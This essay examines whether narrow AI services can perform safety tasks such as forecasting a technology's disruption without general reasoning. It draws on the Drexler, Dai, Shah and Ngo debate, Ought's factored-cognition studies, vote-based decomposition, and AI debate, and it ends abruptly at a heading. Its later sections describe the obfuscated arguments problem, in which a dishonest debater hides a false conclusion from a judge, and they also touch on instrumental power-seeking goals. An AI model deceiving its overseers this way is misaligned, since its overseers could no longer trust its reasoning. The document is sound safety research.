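# Whether narrow AI services for safety tasks can be kept safe without general reasoning

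## What is a narrow AI service, and what counts as general reasoning?

A narrow AI service is an AI system that does one kind of job within set limits. Some people who work on AI safety hope that many such systems together could provide most of what society wants from advanced AI, so that nobody would have to build a single general system that pursues its own goals. Whether that hope is reasonable depends a good deal on what counts as a service.

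Participants in this debate use "service" for both a program that translates contracts from Portuguese into English and an advisory system that estimates how disruptive a new technology will be. Developers can train the translator on millions of translated sentences, and any bilingual reader can check the result. For the advisory system, they have only a few loosely comparable cases from history. It would have to combine engineering, economics, politics and psychology for a situation with no close precedent, and nobody could grade its answer until the technology had already spread.

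### Drexler's services model

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services. His model, Comprehensive AI Services, starts from the way laboratories and companies already produce AI systems. He argues against a picture then common among people who worried about AI, in which one machine improves itself until it far outclasses humanity and then acts on the world to pursue its goals. He calls such a machine an AGI (artificial general intelligence) agent.

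The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as an AI system that produces bounded results for some task, with bounded resources and in bounded time. A bounded result has a clear end, such as a translated page or a finished design. The other two bounds limit the computing power, data and money used, and the time the task may take. Drexler's example of the opposite is a system that makes as much money as it can, with no stopping point.

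Shah says researchers usually make a service by picking a problem, defining a space of candidate systems, writing an objective that scores the candidates, and running an optimisation technique until it finds a good one. The resulting system can then stay fixed. Drexler emphasises this because people who think about AI by analogy with humans tend to overlook it. Unlike a human translator, who keeps learning with every job, a translation program can stay the same between releases while its developers pool data from all the copies in use and train a replacement separately.

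The services model also covers the tasks that make up research and development, such as finding out what a client wants, proposing a design, and training, testing, monitoring and upgrading the system. Drexler expects AI to take over more and more of this work, and in 2017 he could already point to software that searched for better neural-network designs. Better components would improve the development services, which would then produce better components. AI could improve very fast this way without any system rewriting itself.

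The collection is "comprehensive" because one of its services is building new services. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space, with each service as a tile that covers some region of it. The collection matches each request to the nearest tile. If the request falls into a gap, a slower and more resource-intensive layer trains a new system for it. An even broader and slower layer automates research into new architectures, training methods and data. Given time, the collection can do anything a general agent could do, although no single service can. Drexler treats "comprehensive" in the model's name as equivalent to "general" in AGI.

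The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, compared narrow AI services to older machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body. Engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately, and each does its job far better than a body can. Similarly, an AI service that was superb at running presidential campaigns would not help anyone build a rocket.

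Drexler offers the model partly as a description of where AI was already heading and partly as advice to keep going that way. He does not say that the result would be safe. He acknowledges that services could help bad actors and that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents.

### Three meanings of "narrow"

People who call an AI system narrow may mean that it is limited in any of three ways. It may be limited in task, so that it does one kind of job; in knowledge, so that it contains information about only one part of the world; or in reasoning ability, so that it reaches sound conclusions only on the kinds of problem its developers prepared it for. A system can have one of these limits without the others, as four examples show.

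| System | Task | Knowledge | Reasoning ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Narrow: choose a move in a given position | Narrow: the rules and patterns of one game | Narrow: very strong search, of no use off the board |
| Translator | Narrow: render a text in another language | Broad: whatever people write about | In between: enough to work out what a passage means |
| Theorem prover | Narrow: find a proof of a formal statement | Narrow: axioms and earlier results | Narrow but deep: long chains of inference within formal mathematics |
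| Strategic planner | Broad: propose courses of action on whatever a client brings | Broad: people, institutions, technology | Broad: must cope with situations unlike past ones |

A chess engine is the textbook case of a narrow AI service. AI researchers have used games since the field began because, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, the rules limit the scope of the problem and leave out the full complexity of reality. A chess engine needs no information about anything outside the rules. A theorem prover shows that narrow reasoning can be extremely powerful. A machine translator has a tightly bounded task and very broad knowledge, and Drexler uses this combination to argue that a system can draw on a great deal of knowledge and still do only its job.

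A strategic planner can count as a service without being narrow in any of the three senses. Drexler counts strategic advice as a service: the system suggests a set of good options and a human decision-maker picks one, which ends the task. In the discussion below his own summary, Shah also said that a plan maker qualifies. But the limits on such a system apply to what it delivers and what it consumes, not to its abilities. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, complained in 2019 that "service" had come to cover everything from simple image classifiers to strategic planners and AI researchers, and that the more capable services were hard to distinguish from the general AI Drexler meant to contrast them with. The complaint seems fair, since an argument that services are safe does not automatically apply to narrow systems, or vice versa.

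Limits on the task have also become harder to define since 2019. Narrow AI is usually defined as intelligence that works in a single task or domain. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) rejects this definition as inadequate for current systems because of general-purpose models, which developers train on broad data and then use or adapt for many tasks. Calling such a model narrow because it "only does language" makes the idea of a domain meaningless, and calling it general because it does many things with language removes the distinction between narrow and general. The book instead classifies a system by who does the adapting. A system is narrow if people have to tune it to each new task, however many tasks they could tune it to, and by that standard most large models are still narrow. This is a legitimate fourth meaning of "narrow", but it concerns autonomy. Task, knowledge and reasoning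 ability are more useful for judging what a safety service needs. A language model can be broad in its tasks and knowledge, but how far its reasoning extends has to be tested.

### What counts as general reasoning

General reasoning is the ability to reach sound conclusions on unfamiliar questions across many domains, without training on each. It is close to what people mean by general intelligence, though definitions of that term differ. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the breadth and depth of human cognitive skill. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human abilities are a limited set, so a definition based on them should not be called "general". Researchers also disagree about whether generality comes in degrees. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues distinguished only narrow and general breadth, while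 Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the split and proposed five levels.

Assessing AI services for safety tasks doesn't require deciding whether human ability is the right standard for general reasoning. The amount of general reasoning does matter, because an adviser on new technologies might need a good deal of it, though not as much as a person has.

A more important difference is whether the system can train on a new subject before answering. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competence in any domain, given enough time and information. Drexler's collection of services could meet that definition, since it can build whatever it lacks. General reasoning as defined here is more demanding, because the system has to answer without first training on the new subject. The distinction hardly matters when examples are plentiful,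 because the collection can train a new service after a short wait. It matters more when examples are scarce, because the development services have little to train on and waiting does not produce more.

Alexander raised this worry using the example of planning a defence against nuclear attack. People who work on such problems rely on common sense, which comes from understanding thousands of other domains "from gardening to ballistics". According to Alexander, Drexler would answer that some tasks may need new kinds of system, with fairly complete models of the world and the ability to reason across domains and learn on the fly. Drexler would still consider such a system a service, and he thinks it would not have to be an agent.

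This answer keeps the services model intact by allowing services to reason generally. It is a defense of the claim that a system can reason generally without acting as an agent, and it offers no support for the hope that a world of services would be a world of narrow reasoners.

### Optimisers, agents and instrumental goals

An optimiser is a system that searches possible outputs for ones that score well on an objective. The chess engine is one, and so is a program that tries millions of wing shapes and prints the ten with the least drag. An agent is a system that chooses actions in the world in pursuit of a goal over time. The wing program stops when it has printed its list, so it is an optimiser but not an agent. A program that ran a wing factory, bought materials and adjusted its plans from month to month to raise profits would be both.

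Drexler gives theorem proving, book translation and design optimisation as examples of intelligent work that needs no agent in the usual sense. He concedes that the boundary between services and agents is blurred, and that several services working together might begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

Agents attract special concern because of convergent instrumental goals, which are aims that help with almost any long-term goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, listed five: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. A modest goal does not by itself prevent an agent from pursuing these aims. Drexler recalls a remark from around 1990 by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that a machine built to play the best possible chess could serve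 that end by turning every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery. The machine's task is narrow, but it has no limit on the resources it may use, and Drexler's definition of a service includes such a limit.

### The services that would make people safer

A risk-reducing service is one whose availability lowers the chance of catastrophe, such as sound advice on the effects of a new technology. A risk-increasing service, such as one for designing dangerous technology or for mass manipulation, raises that chance. Many services do both, so the labels describe their net effect.

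Dai is particularly concerned with what he calls human safety problems, the ways human judgement and values fail under new conditions, manipulation or great power. Machine learning models often work well on inputs like those they were trained on and badly on others, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be more reliable. Some of the failures might be accidental. AI systems might give people power faster than their moral development can keep up, or supply far stronger versions of today's addictive games and social media. A system sincerely trying to help could produce a wrong but extremely persuasive moral argument. People might also cause such failures deliberately, since anyone with a capable AI system has a reason to use it to shift other people's values to their own advantage.

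When Dai complained that Drexler had given such problems only three short paragraphs, Shah replied that developers could build services for them too. He suggested the adviser on disruptive technologies, as well as services that would consider how far human values are underdetermined, whether a plan closes off later options, and what blind spots people have.

The two kinds of help that matter most for the argument are value clarification and persuasion support. Value clarification helps people work out what they want or ought to want. Persuasion support helps people judge, resist or honestly make attempts to persuade, so it can serve the speaker, by drafting a more convincing speech, or the audience, by pointing out where the speech misleads. The same software might do both jobs, but they require different abilities. The speaker's tool can try out wordings and count how many listeners change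 their minds, whereas the audience's tool needs some way to tell manipulation from a good argument.

Dai objected to the services model in 2019, arguing that many services that reduce risk, especially those for human safety problems, seem to need advanced general reasoning, while many that increase risk need only a technical problem solver or some other narrow optimiser. The dangerous services would then probably arrive first, and a world of AI services would be unsafe and hard to make safe.

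The objection combines two questions that require different evidence: whether the tasks that would make people safer need general reasoning, and whether systems without general reasoning are safe. For example, proving that value clarification needs general reasoning would not show whether a pathogen-design program that lacks it is safe to have in the world.

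## Why might safety services need general reasoning when dangerous ones do not?

Dai raised the objection in a comment on Richard Ngo's blog post *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Ngo, an AI researcher, had discussed the services model with Drexler over several months. He was sceptical of many of the model's conclusions, but the first version of his post ended by suggesting that people look for ways to make modular, bounded AI systems more competitive, to make a world of services more likely. Dai thought nobody should push for such a world before asking in what order its services would arrive.

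### The ordering argument

Dai's argument takes up only a few lines. Written out in steps, it runs:

1. Many risk-reducing services, especially those for human safety problems, need high-level general reasoning.
2. Many risk-increasing services need only technical problem-solving or some other narrow kind of optimisation.
3. A service that needs less arrives earlier than one that needs more.
4. So a world of services will probably meet many of its dangers before it has the services that would protect people from them.

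Dai left the third step implicit. He granted that an AGI agent would also be highly unsafe by default, but thought safety research might make one safe. He was less hopeful about a world of services, so he opposed promoting the services model, at least until people understood the strategic situation better.

The three premises are all at least partly empirical. For the first, what counts as protecting someone's judgement is a philosophical question, but engineers can find out by trying whether some method short of general reasoning would provide that protection. Anyone can check the second by looking for harmful tools that work without any broad understanding. The third is a generalisation about how technology develops, and it depends on where developers spend their money. The conclusion also assumes, though Dai does not say so, that the delay lasts long enough for serious harm and that nothing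 else, such as human institutions, provides protection in the meantime.

Dai described all this as a "feeling". He wrote that predicting the order properly would require working out how services depend on one another and on advances in algorithms, concepts and computing power. He expected this to be so hard that forecasts about the safety of a services world should have very wide error bars until late in the process. He complained that people were treating services as interchangeable, or assuming that the protective ones would be available when needed.

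Ngo accepted the point. He called his closing sentences shallowly analysed, retracted them and wrote a more cautious ending. In the revised post, he values the services model more as a research agenda than as a forecast, and he recommends studying how modular systems "might be safer (or more dangerous) than alternatives". He did not adopt Dai's view that a services world is unsafe, and he kept his judgement that superintelligent collections of services would be much less likely than unified agents to cause an existential catastrophe. The retraction therefore suggests that Ngo had overlooked the question of order, but it is only weak evidence that Dai was right.

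### Who would build the protective services?

Shah was more hopeful. In the discussion below his summary, he argued that a services world would already depend on services for testing, monitoring and red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). It would also have services for checking that people approve of a system's objective. He thought it would be fairly easy to add some for human safety problems. Besides the ones that would assess disruption, blind spots and lost options, he suggested a service to work out what a cautious attitude to risk implies about a particular plan.

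Dai asked how anyone would build safety services, using the adviser on disruptive technologies as his test case. He pointed out that there are few historical cases to learn from, and that lessons from old technologies carry over poorly to a new one in a changed society. For example, a forecaster trained in 1995 on railways, electricity and television might have predicted social media's speed of adoption and fall in costs well, but none of its training cases would have involved software that picks what each person sees next.

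A forecaster built from narrow AI would tend to miss a technology's novel consequences, which are the ones people most need to hear about. A general-purpose reasoner might catch them, but Dai argued that by the time one existed, AI would already have created many technologies that are risky for people to face. Such a reasoner could also replace many of the narrow services, so the world would no longer be the one Drexler describes.

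Dai also did not see how users could tell whether to believe the adviser, unless it was a thin wrapper around a general AI that people already had good reason to trust.

Shah admitted that he could not say how to build these services. He was confident because AI systems had kept taking on more complex tasks, and he expected systems specialised for particular domains to continue that trend. He agreed that the few concrete designs Dai had considered would not work. His main reply was that many simple services could together answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

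Dai found that view sensible, but thought that the crucial safety services might appear only high up in such a tree of services, or outside it, and that it would be hard to limit access to the services lower down. For example, an adviser on new technologies might draw on components for chemistry, economics and simulation, and people could use each of those directly, for good or bad purposes, long before anyone had assembled the adviser. Shah said this seemed right and that he didn't think anyone disputed it.

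He also invited Dai to list services that would help with human safety problems. Dai put this off because he thought people could easily become complacent if they imagined useful services without asking whether they were feasible, or how well they would work by the time people needed them.

Dai's argument about narrow forecasters is persuasive for technologies with no real precedent. But most technologies resemble earlier ones in some respects, and a forecaster that covered only those respects would still be of some use if its users knew what it left out.

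His claim that a general reasoner would come too late is less well supported. One argument for it is that narrow services will already have produced the dangerous technologies, but that is the conclusion of the ordering argument, so it can't also be evidence for that argument. The other is that whoever builds the general reasoner will use it to develop new technology before asking it for advice. Commercial pressure makes this likely, but a developer or a government could choose otherwise.

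If the advice does come from a general reasoner, its safety depends on whether people can trust a general system, a problem the services model was supposed to reduce. Ngo describes a similar dilemma for the whole model. More powerful services are harder to make safe, but it is harder to combine many weaker ones into something that can compete with a unified agent.

### The comparison with the polynomial hierarchy

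Dai had a more general reason for expecting technical progress to outpace protective progress. It came from computational complexity, a field of computer science that classifies problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with their size. Work counts as efficient if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.

Take a school that needs an exam timetable in which no pupil has two exams at once. Finding one may require an enormous search, but checking a finished timetable is quick. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions with this property: if the answer is yes, there is a short proof of it that a computer can check efficiently. In symbols, the question has the form

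∃y R(x, y)

where x is the problem (the pupils and their exams), y is a proposed solution (a timetable), and R is the efficient check. The symbol ∃ means "there is".

Now suppose an engineer asks whether a certain electronic circuit could be replaced by a smaller one that does the same job. Showing her a smaller circuit does not settle it, because the two have to agree on every possible input, and a circuit with 100 on-off inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ of them. This question has the form

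∃y ∀z R(x, y, z)

where ∀ means "for every": there is a smaller circuit y such that, for every input z, it gives the same output as the original. A further step gives ∃y ∀z ∃w R(x, y, z, w), which has the shape of an argument: there is a proposal such that for every objection there is a reply.

The polynomial hierarchy is a series of classes that allow more and more of these alternations, with a fixed number at each level. Most computer scientists believe that every level contains harder problems than the one below. Letting the number of alternations grow with the size of the problem gives a class called PSPACE, which they believe is larger than the whole hierarchy.

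While Drexler's report was still circulating as a draft, Dai worried in a short post that several approaches to making AI safe would mainly speed up intellectual progress on problems low in this hierarchy. That would be bad if people most need progress on problems, such as those in philosophy, that are high in the hierarchy or outside it, or that nobody knows how to restate as lower ones.

*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (Dai, 2019) likens mathematics to NP because a mathematician can settle a dispute by producing a proof, perhaps after a round or two of finding and repairing flaws. In philosophy, by contrast, there may be no fixed number of rounds after which the argument is over. Dai compares philosophy to a machine that can keep revising its answer. The machine may eventually stop at the right answer, but an observer cannot tell whether the current one is final.

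People train and supervise AI largely by checking its output, so AI services can most easily help with work that people can check. For example, a chemist can test whether a molecule binds to its target. There is no similar test for whether it is wise to allow a new technology, so a minister who asks gets arguments and counterarguments.

AI might also help with the checking. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger ranks safety proposals by the hardest class of problems on which a person with limited time could trust the AI's answer. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. If the judge accepts only what she can verify herself, debate reaches only NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. If she knows that both debaters are playing optimally, it could in principle reach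 PSPACE, which is thought to include much harder problems. But real debaters may not play optimally.

The comparison to complexity classes is loose. These classes describe how the work of solving a problem grows with its size, across an infinite family of precisely stated problems. Whether to allow a given technology is a single question that nobody has stated precisely and that may have no one right answer. The classes also usually describe the worst case, so a particular problem from a hard class may be easy.

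A more serious objection to Dai's argument is that a problem can have many alternations without needing general reasoning. A Go program can handle long chains of move and reply without any information about the world beyond the board. The adviser on technology needs general reasoning for a different reason, since an objection to its forecast can come from economics, psychology, law or any other field. So the hierarchy helps explain why safety questions are hard to settle, but gives little reason to think that only a general reasoner can deal with them.

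Dangerous and protective tasks also don't divide neatly between the low and high levels. Planning an attack that will succeed however the defenders respond is a problem with alternations, while a service that looks for blind spots could point to one overlooked flaw in a plan, which people could check themselves. Only a guarantee that no flaws remain has the harder "for every" form, and even some of those guarantees are achievable. Drexler mentions practical operating systems with mathematical proofs of security.

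### "Unopposed preparation"

In his report, Drexler expects services with far more than human ability to exist before any AGI agent does. He argues that people could use these services to prepare strong defences while there was no hostile agent to oppose them, so the world would be ready for an agent that appeared later. He calls this "unopposed preparation".

The preparation would begin with design contests in which AI systems play attackers and defenders. To find defences with an ample margin of safety, the simulations would use physics that favours the attackers and give the defenders much larger resources. People would then deploy those defences in advance, monitor the physical capabilities of anyone they had reason to distrust, and intervene where necessary. Drexler calls this an abstract sketch and sets aside the question of how governments and other powerful actors would agree on it.

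Dai asked why there would be a period for preparing defences before anyone built an AGI agent, since somebody could assemble one from existing services, or use those services to design one, as soon as it was possible. Shah replied on Drexler's behalf that there would be little point, because the services could already do anything the agent could, though Shah himself expected unified agents to work better. Dai answered that many people would be motivated by the chance to take over the world before the defences were ready. He added that if agents were hardly more capable than services, ordinary policing and military defence could deal with them, and Drexler would not need a special period to prepare.

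Dai guessed that the predicted delay rested on Drexler's view that AGI agents require conceptual breakthroughs and services do not. He was unconvinced, because he thought someone could simply connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and connect both to the internet. Shah thought this system would differ in important ways from the agent Drexler had in mind, because nobody would have trained it as a whole towards a single long-term goal, and people could read the plans before it carried them out. Shah also pointed out that existing training methods all optimise over limited periods, so it was unclear how to use them to build an agent with very long-term goals. That is some reason to expect a delay, but not enough to judge whether it would last a month or twenty years.

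Peter McCluskey noticed that Drexler's analysis also depends on relatively responsible organisations developing the full range of services well before anyone else has something equally powerful. He considered this assumption plausible but one of the weakest parts of the analysis.

Even if the interval is real and no AGI agents oppose the preparation, people with bad intentions could, because they would have the services too. Drexler also warns that services could make dangerous agents easier to build. The defences he proposes do count against a sweeping version of Dai's first premise, since much of the work on secure software, sensors and physical barriers is technical and can be tested. However, they protect people from force, and a physically secure population could still lose its judgement to manipulation, which is the kind of problem Dai was mainly concerned with.

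### Does the service that needs less arrive earlier?

Technical skill and general reasoning are different abilities, and neither includes the other. A system might reason soundly about society and be poor at chemistry. Whether protective or dangerous services arrive first therefore depends on which ability developers produce first and what they choose to build with it. But if a protective service needed everything a dangerous one needs, plus general reasoning, the dangerous one would become possible first or at the same time.

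Ngo suggests one reason technical skill might come first. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on examples, could go on succeeding wherever data are plentiful without producing general reasoning. A network could learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, and still not understand law as people do. If so, Dai's order would follow, because examples are abundant for many technical tasks and scarce for unprecedented situations. The distinction is less clear now that one general-purpose model can serve for both kinds of task.

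Dai and Shah returned to the question of order a few weeks later, when they discussed Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019). Both thought that people are better at technology than at philosophy, but they disagreed about whether AI would widen the gap. Shah thought the gap might shrink because philosophy might have more room to improve. He reasoned that humans are only just capable of philosophy, while even animals have some capacity for technology. He described this intuition as fragile and probably wrong.

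Dai gave two reasons for expecting the gap to grow. First, the market pays for technical ability, so AI designers may neglect philosophical ability. Second, the obvious way of training AI to do philosophy seemed risky to him. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and changing how one does both in light of past arguments. Machine learning might learn to evaluate ideas, but there are few examples of people coming up with important new ones, and nobody can record the gradual change in a thinker's outlook. A system that had learned only to evaluate could search for whatever arguments it scored highest, and Dai saw no good reason to be confident that this would end well.

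Dai's argument about money seems the stronger of the two because it holds whichever ability is harder to build. It also implies that the order in which services are developed depends partly on policy. A government or foundation could pay for protective services that the market neglects, although funding would not supply the missing training data.

### Could people supply the general reasoning themselves?

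Dai's second premise is easy to accept when a person uses the service. A program can keep people watching by counting minutes of attention without understanding why they watch, and it can design a toxin without understanding politics. But the toxin does no harm until somebody chooses a target, obtains materials and avoids the police. The dangerous service can be narrow because its user does the general reasoning. If we assume attackers can supply this reasoning, we should assume defenders can too, so a protective service could be a set of narrow tools used by people who reason for themselves.

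Commenters on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* suggested ways software could help people think through hard questions. One, who wanted to understand conscious experience, said that a search engine already helped by finding the newest and most cited articles, and that software might next map the arguments. Another suggestion was a service that asks a person a series of simpler questions and then shows what the answers imply about the hard one. A panel judging a new technology could use similar tools to look up historical parallels, model the effects on prices and list the groups likely to lose out. The panel would then decide what the findings meant as a whole.

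This is a good reply to the claim that protective *services* must reason generally, and it weakens Dai's first premise considerably. It weakens the conclusion less, because attackers and defenders may not gain equally from narrow tools. The toxin designer has a definite goal, can test each attempt and needs to succeed only once, whereas the panel must make a judgement that no test will confirm in time. Suppose the panel needs ten weeks, one to gather facts and nine to weigh them. Tools that gathered the facts instantly would save it only one week.

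Dai describes philosophical reasoning as general but painfully slow, and notes that people have worked on some of its problems for thousands of years. The panel members could also be targets of manipulation, in which case the reasoning they contribute would itself need protecting.

Defenders can make up for being slow by delaying a technology while they weigh it, but only if someone can keep the underlying services out of general use, which Dai expected to be hard. Otherwise they need to weigh it faster, by finding parts of the work that they can safely hand over to narrow tools.

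## Can a hard safety task be divided among narrow services?

One way to give narrow tools part of a hard judgement is to split it into questions small enough for them to answer. In his main reply to Dai, Shah described a tree with the hard question at the top and smaller and smaller subquestions below it, down to ones a simple system can answer. If such trees exist for safety tasks, no single service has to reason generally, and Dai's first premise is false.

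Researchers use the term factored cognition for the general idea of many workers carrying out a complex piece of thinking together, while each sees only a small part of it. Shah had in mind iterated amplification, a training method based on factored cognition and proposed by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of a model, each of which handles one subquestion. Developers then train a new model to give the team's answers directly. The person goes on to harder questions with copies of the new model, and the cycle repeats.

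Each answer is then built, at least in principle, from steps that were easy for whoever did them. But amplification uses these small steps to train one general model that answers all kinds of questions, whereas in a world of narrow services the steps would have to stay separate.

### A tree for one question

Suppose a company plans to sell an earpiece that tells its wearer, with 90% accuracy, whether the other person in a conversation is lying. A ministry wants to know how disruptive the earpiece will be. The table shows part of a possible tree of questions, and the skills needed to split each question and combine the answers.

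| Question | Choosing the subquestions | Joining the answers |
|---|---|---|
| How disruptive will the earpiece be? | Broad judgement: the important effects may lie in any part of life | Broad judgement: the effects interact and have no common unit |
| How many people will own one in five years? | Mostly routine (price, past sales), but someone must decide which past devices were similar | Narrow: a standard sales model |
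| How often will it be wrong outside the laboratory? | Narrow: a list of languages, ages and settings | Narrow: a weighted average |
| What will people do differently once it is common? | Broad judgement: it takes someone to notice who now depends on not being found out | Broad judgement: one group's response changes another's |
| What will one cost to make? | None needed: a leaf | None needed |

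Narrow services could do most of the work in the second, third and fifth rows, but the fourth is harder. A planner who thinks of lying mainly as fraud will ask about insurance claims and job interviews. She may never ask about a woman who keeps her violent husband from learning that she is preparing to leave him. The leaves won't add that question, because they only answer the questions they are given.

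Combining the services' answers raises a similar difficulty, because the answers can affect each other. If many people own the earpiece, others will guard their speech, which changes what the earpiece can detect and perhaps how many people want one. Each service's estimate, of sales or of error rates, would be sensible on its own but would not account for the other.

The ministry could avoid deciding how to divide the task each time by using a fixed checklist, with headings such as cost, employment, crime and privacy. People would do the general reasoning once, when they drew up the list. This would save work for technologies whose effects fall under the usual headings. But Dai was concerned about novel consequences, which a checklist based on past technologies is likely to miss.

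### When the split is known in advance

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied factored cognition with human workers before language models were good enough to replace them. It built two web applications (Ought, 2018). In Mosaic, participants answered questions by asking further questions. Relay was built to see how people would divide a problem if nobody imposed that structure. Ought expected reasoning about the work itself, such as which piece to give to which person next, to be critical to the approach.

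*Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes an experiment in which people worked on problems in short turns and passed them on. One of the problems about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. Someone could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. The step was clear and easy to separate, but mathematics has unusually many such steps.

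Ought (2020) then turned from producing answers to checking them. The workers judged arguments for claims about film reviews, some of which were false claims. Each worker saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. They did no better than chance when judging the top claim alone, but their combined verdicts did better than chance across a range of settings once the argument had one or two layers of supporting steps. They caught some false claims because the arguments for them tended to contain an implausible step.

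This is modest evidence that people with very little context can help judge something they have not read. Ought called its analysis exploratory, and the workers received the arguments already divided into steps.

Early language models showed another weakness of long chains, which is that one wrong step makes the steps after it wrong too. EleutherAI, a research group, gave GPT-3 arithmetic expressions nested inside one another. With one level of nesting, the model got 66% right when it worked step by step and 15% when it answered directly. With three levels, it got 17% and under 2%. Splitting the problem into steps helped a great deal at every depth, but accuracy still fell sharply as the nesting deepened.

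In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) largely solved this problem for one kind of task. They tested their system on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The system gave each move to a fresh call of a small language model, gpt-4.1-mini. Each call received the position of the disks, the previous move and the rule for choosing the next one, and returned a move and the new position.

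Several calls voted on every move. The system accepted an answer once it had k more votes than any other. If a single call is right with probability p, and all wrong calls agree on the same wrong answer (the worst case), the accepted answer is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The chance that a task of s steps contains no error is the chance of getting each step right, raised to the power s. Without voting, a model that is right 99% of the time at each step would finish a thousand steps with no errors about once in 23,000 attempts. If an answer must lead by four votes to be accepted, the same model would finish a million steps with no errors about 99% of the time. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain practical.

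In the actual run, a lead of three votes was enough. The system also discarded any response that was too long or in the wrong format, because a rambling response usually means the model's reasoning has gone wrong. One move took 18 rounds of voting, but the final solution had no errors.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. Both assumptions are reasonable for moving a disk but much less reasonable for the earpiece. If every copy of a model fails to account for the woman with the violent husband, a vote among a hundred copies won't correct the error, and their agreement will make the forecast look more reliable than it is.

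The experimenters also supplied the strategy. If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move that did not involve it. This rule solves the puzzle, so the model only had to carry it out. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish "insights" about how to solve a problem from "execution", and they tested execution. They leave open whether there are important problems that cannot be divided this way, or whose division would take too many resources to find.

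In a smaller test, the system chose its own way to split the task. Some agents proposed ways to break a multiplication into two simpler problems, and others voted on the proposals. At the highest voting setting, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right and about 95% of products of two six-digit numbers. This is a step towards automatic decomposition, but schools already teach a method for splitting multiplications, and anyone can check the result.

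### A test on open-ended questions

Forecasting is closer to the ministry's problem, because there is no standard way to divide the questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) sampled 500 questions from a larger set about events in late 2025, such as whether a regulator would approve a certain drug by the end of the year. For each question, an AI agent wrote three to five subquestions. GPT-5 researched and answered these, and Gemini 3 Pro made the final forecast using all the material. In the comparison condition, Gemini 3 Pro had only GPT-5's research on the main question.

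The researchers measured the forecasts' accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Perfect forecasts score 0, and forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25. Subquestions improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions, the forecasts made with subquestions scored better in 94.4% of the samples, so the small gain is probably real.

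It is also hard to say how much of the gain came from dividing the question, because the subquestions involved extra research, done two days later than the rest. According to the component scores, the probabilities matched actual frequencies more closely, but the forecasts became slightly worse at separating the events that happened from those that did not. The subquestions seem to have helped the forecaster judge how confident to be, but there is little sign that they gave it new insight into particular cases.

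This is a better test of the decomposition reply than the disk puzzle, because nobody supplied the split in advance. But general-purpose models did all the work, including splitting the questions and combining the answers, so the result is evidence that decomposition can help a general reasoner. A test of narrow services would have to replace those models with specialised parts and check whether the forecasts stayed as accurate. The questions also had clear answers within three months, so the researchers could find out that the subquestions helped, whereas the ministry would have to wait years to learn whether its tree was good.

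### Flaws that nobody can locate

Even a good tree can mislead if someone builds it to deceive. In 2020 Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, which arose in work on debate between AI systems. A dishonest debater can present a long argument with so many plausible steps that its opponent cannot say which one is wrong, even when it knows the conclusion is false.

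Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime but does not reveal its divisors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime and offers as proof a thousand smaller claims, each that the number has no divisor in a certain range. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but cannot tell which, and the dishonest debater may not know either. If the honest debater picks a claim at random, she will nearly always pick a true one.

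The judge in this example could run the quick test herself, but there is no such test for the earpiece. A report might conclude that the earpiece is harmless based on four hundred separate findings, each of which an expert in the relevant field would accept. Small overstatements across the findings could add up to a false conclusion. An honest critic might have good general reasons to distrust that conclusion but be unable to show that any single finding is seriously wrong. This is a serious problem for the kind of checking that Ought studied, which depends on false claims having a visibly weak step.

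In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed an answer called prover–estimator debate. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then has to pick a probability to dispute, and the debate continues on that point. The estimator no longer has to find the flaw, because slight doubts about each of a thousand steps can be enough to make a conclusion that needs them all unlikely.

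Honest debaters can provably succeed under this debate scheme without far more computing power than their opponents, provided that true claims have stable supporting arguments. An argument is stable if its conclusion does not depend on tiny differences in the probabilities of its steps. That seems plausible for much of science, where independent lines of evidence often support one result. Forecasts about a new technology may well lack this stability, since a small change in how fast people adopt it could reverse the conclusion. The scheme also relies on a judge to settle the smallest claims correctly.

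### Plans that pass between services

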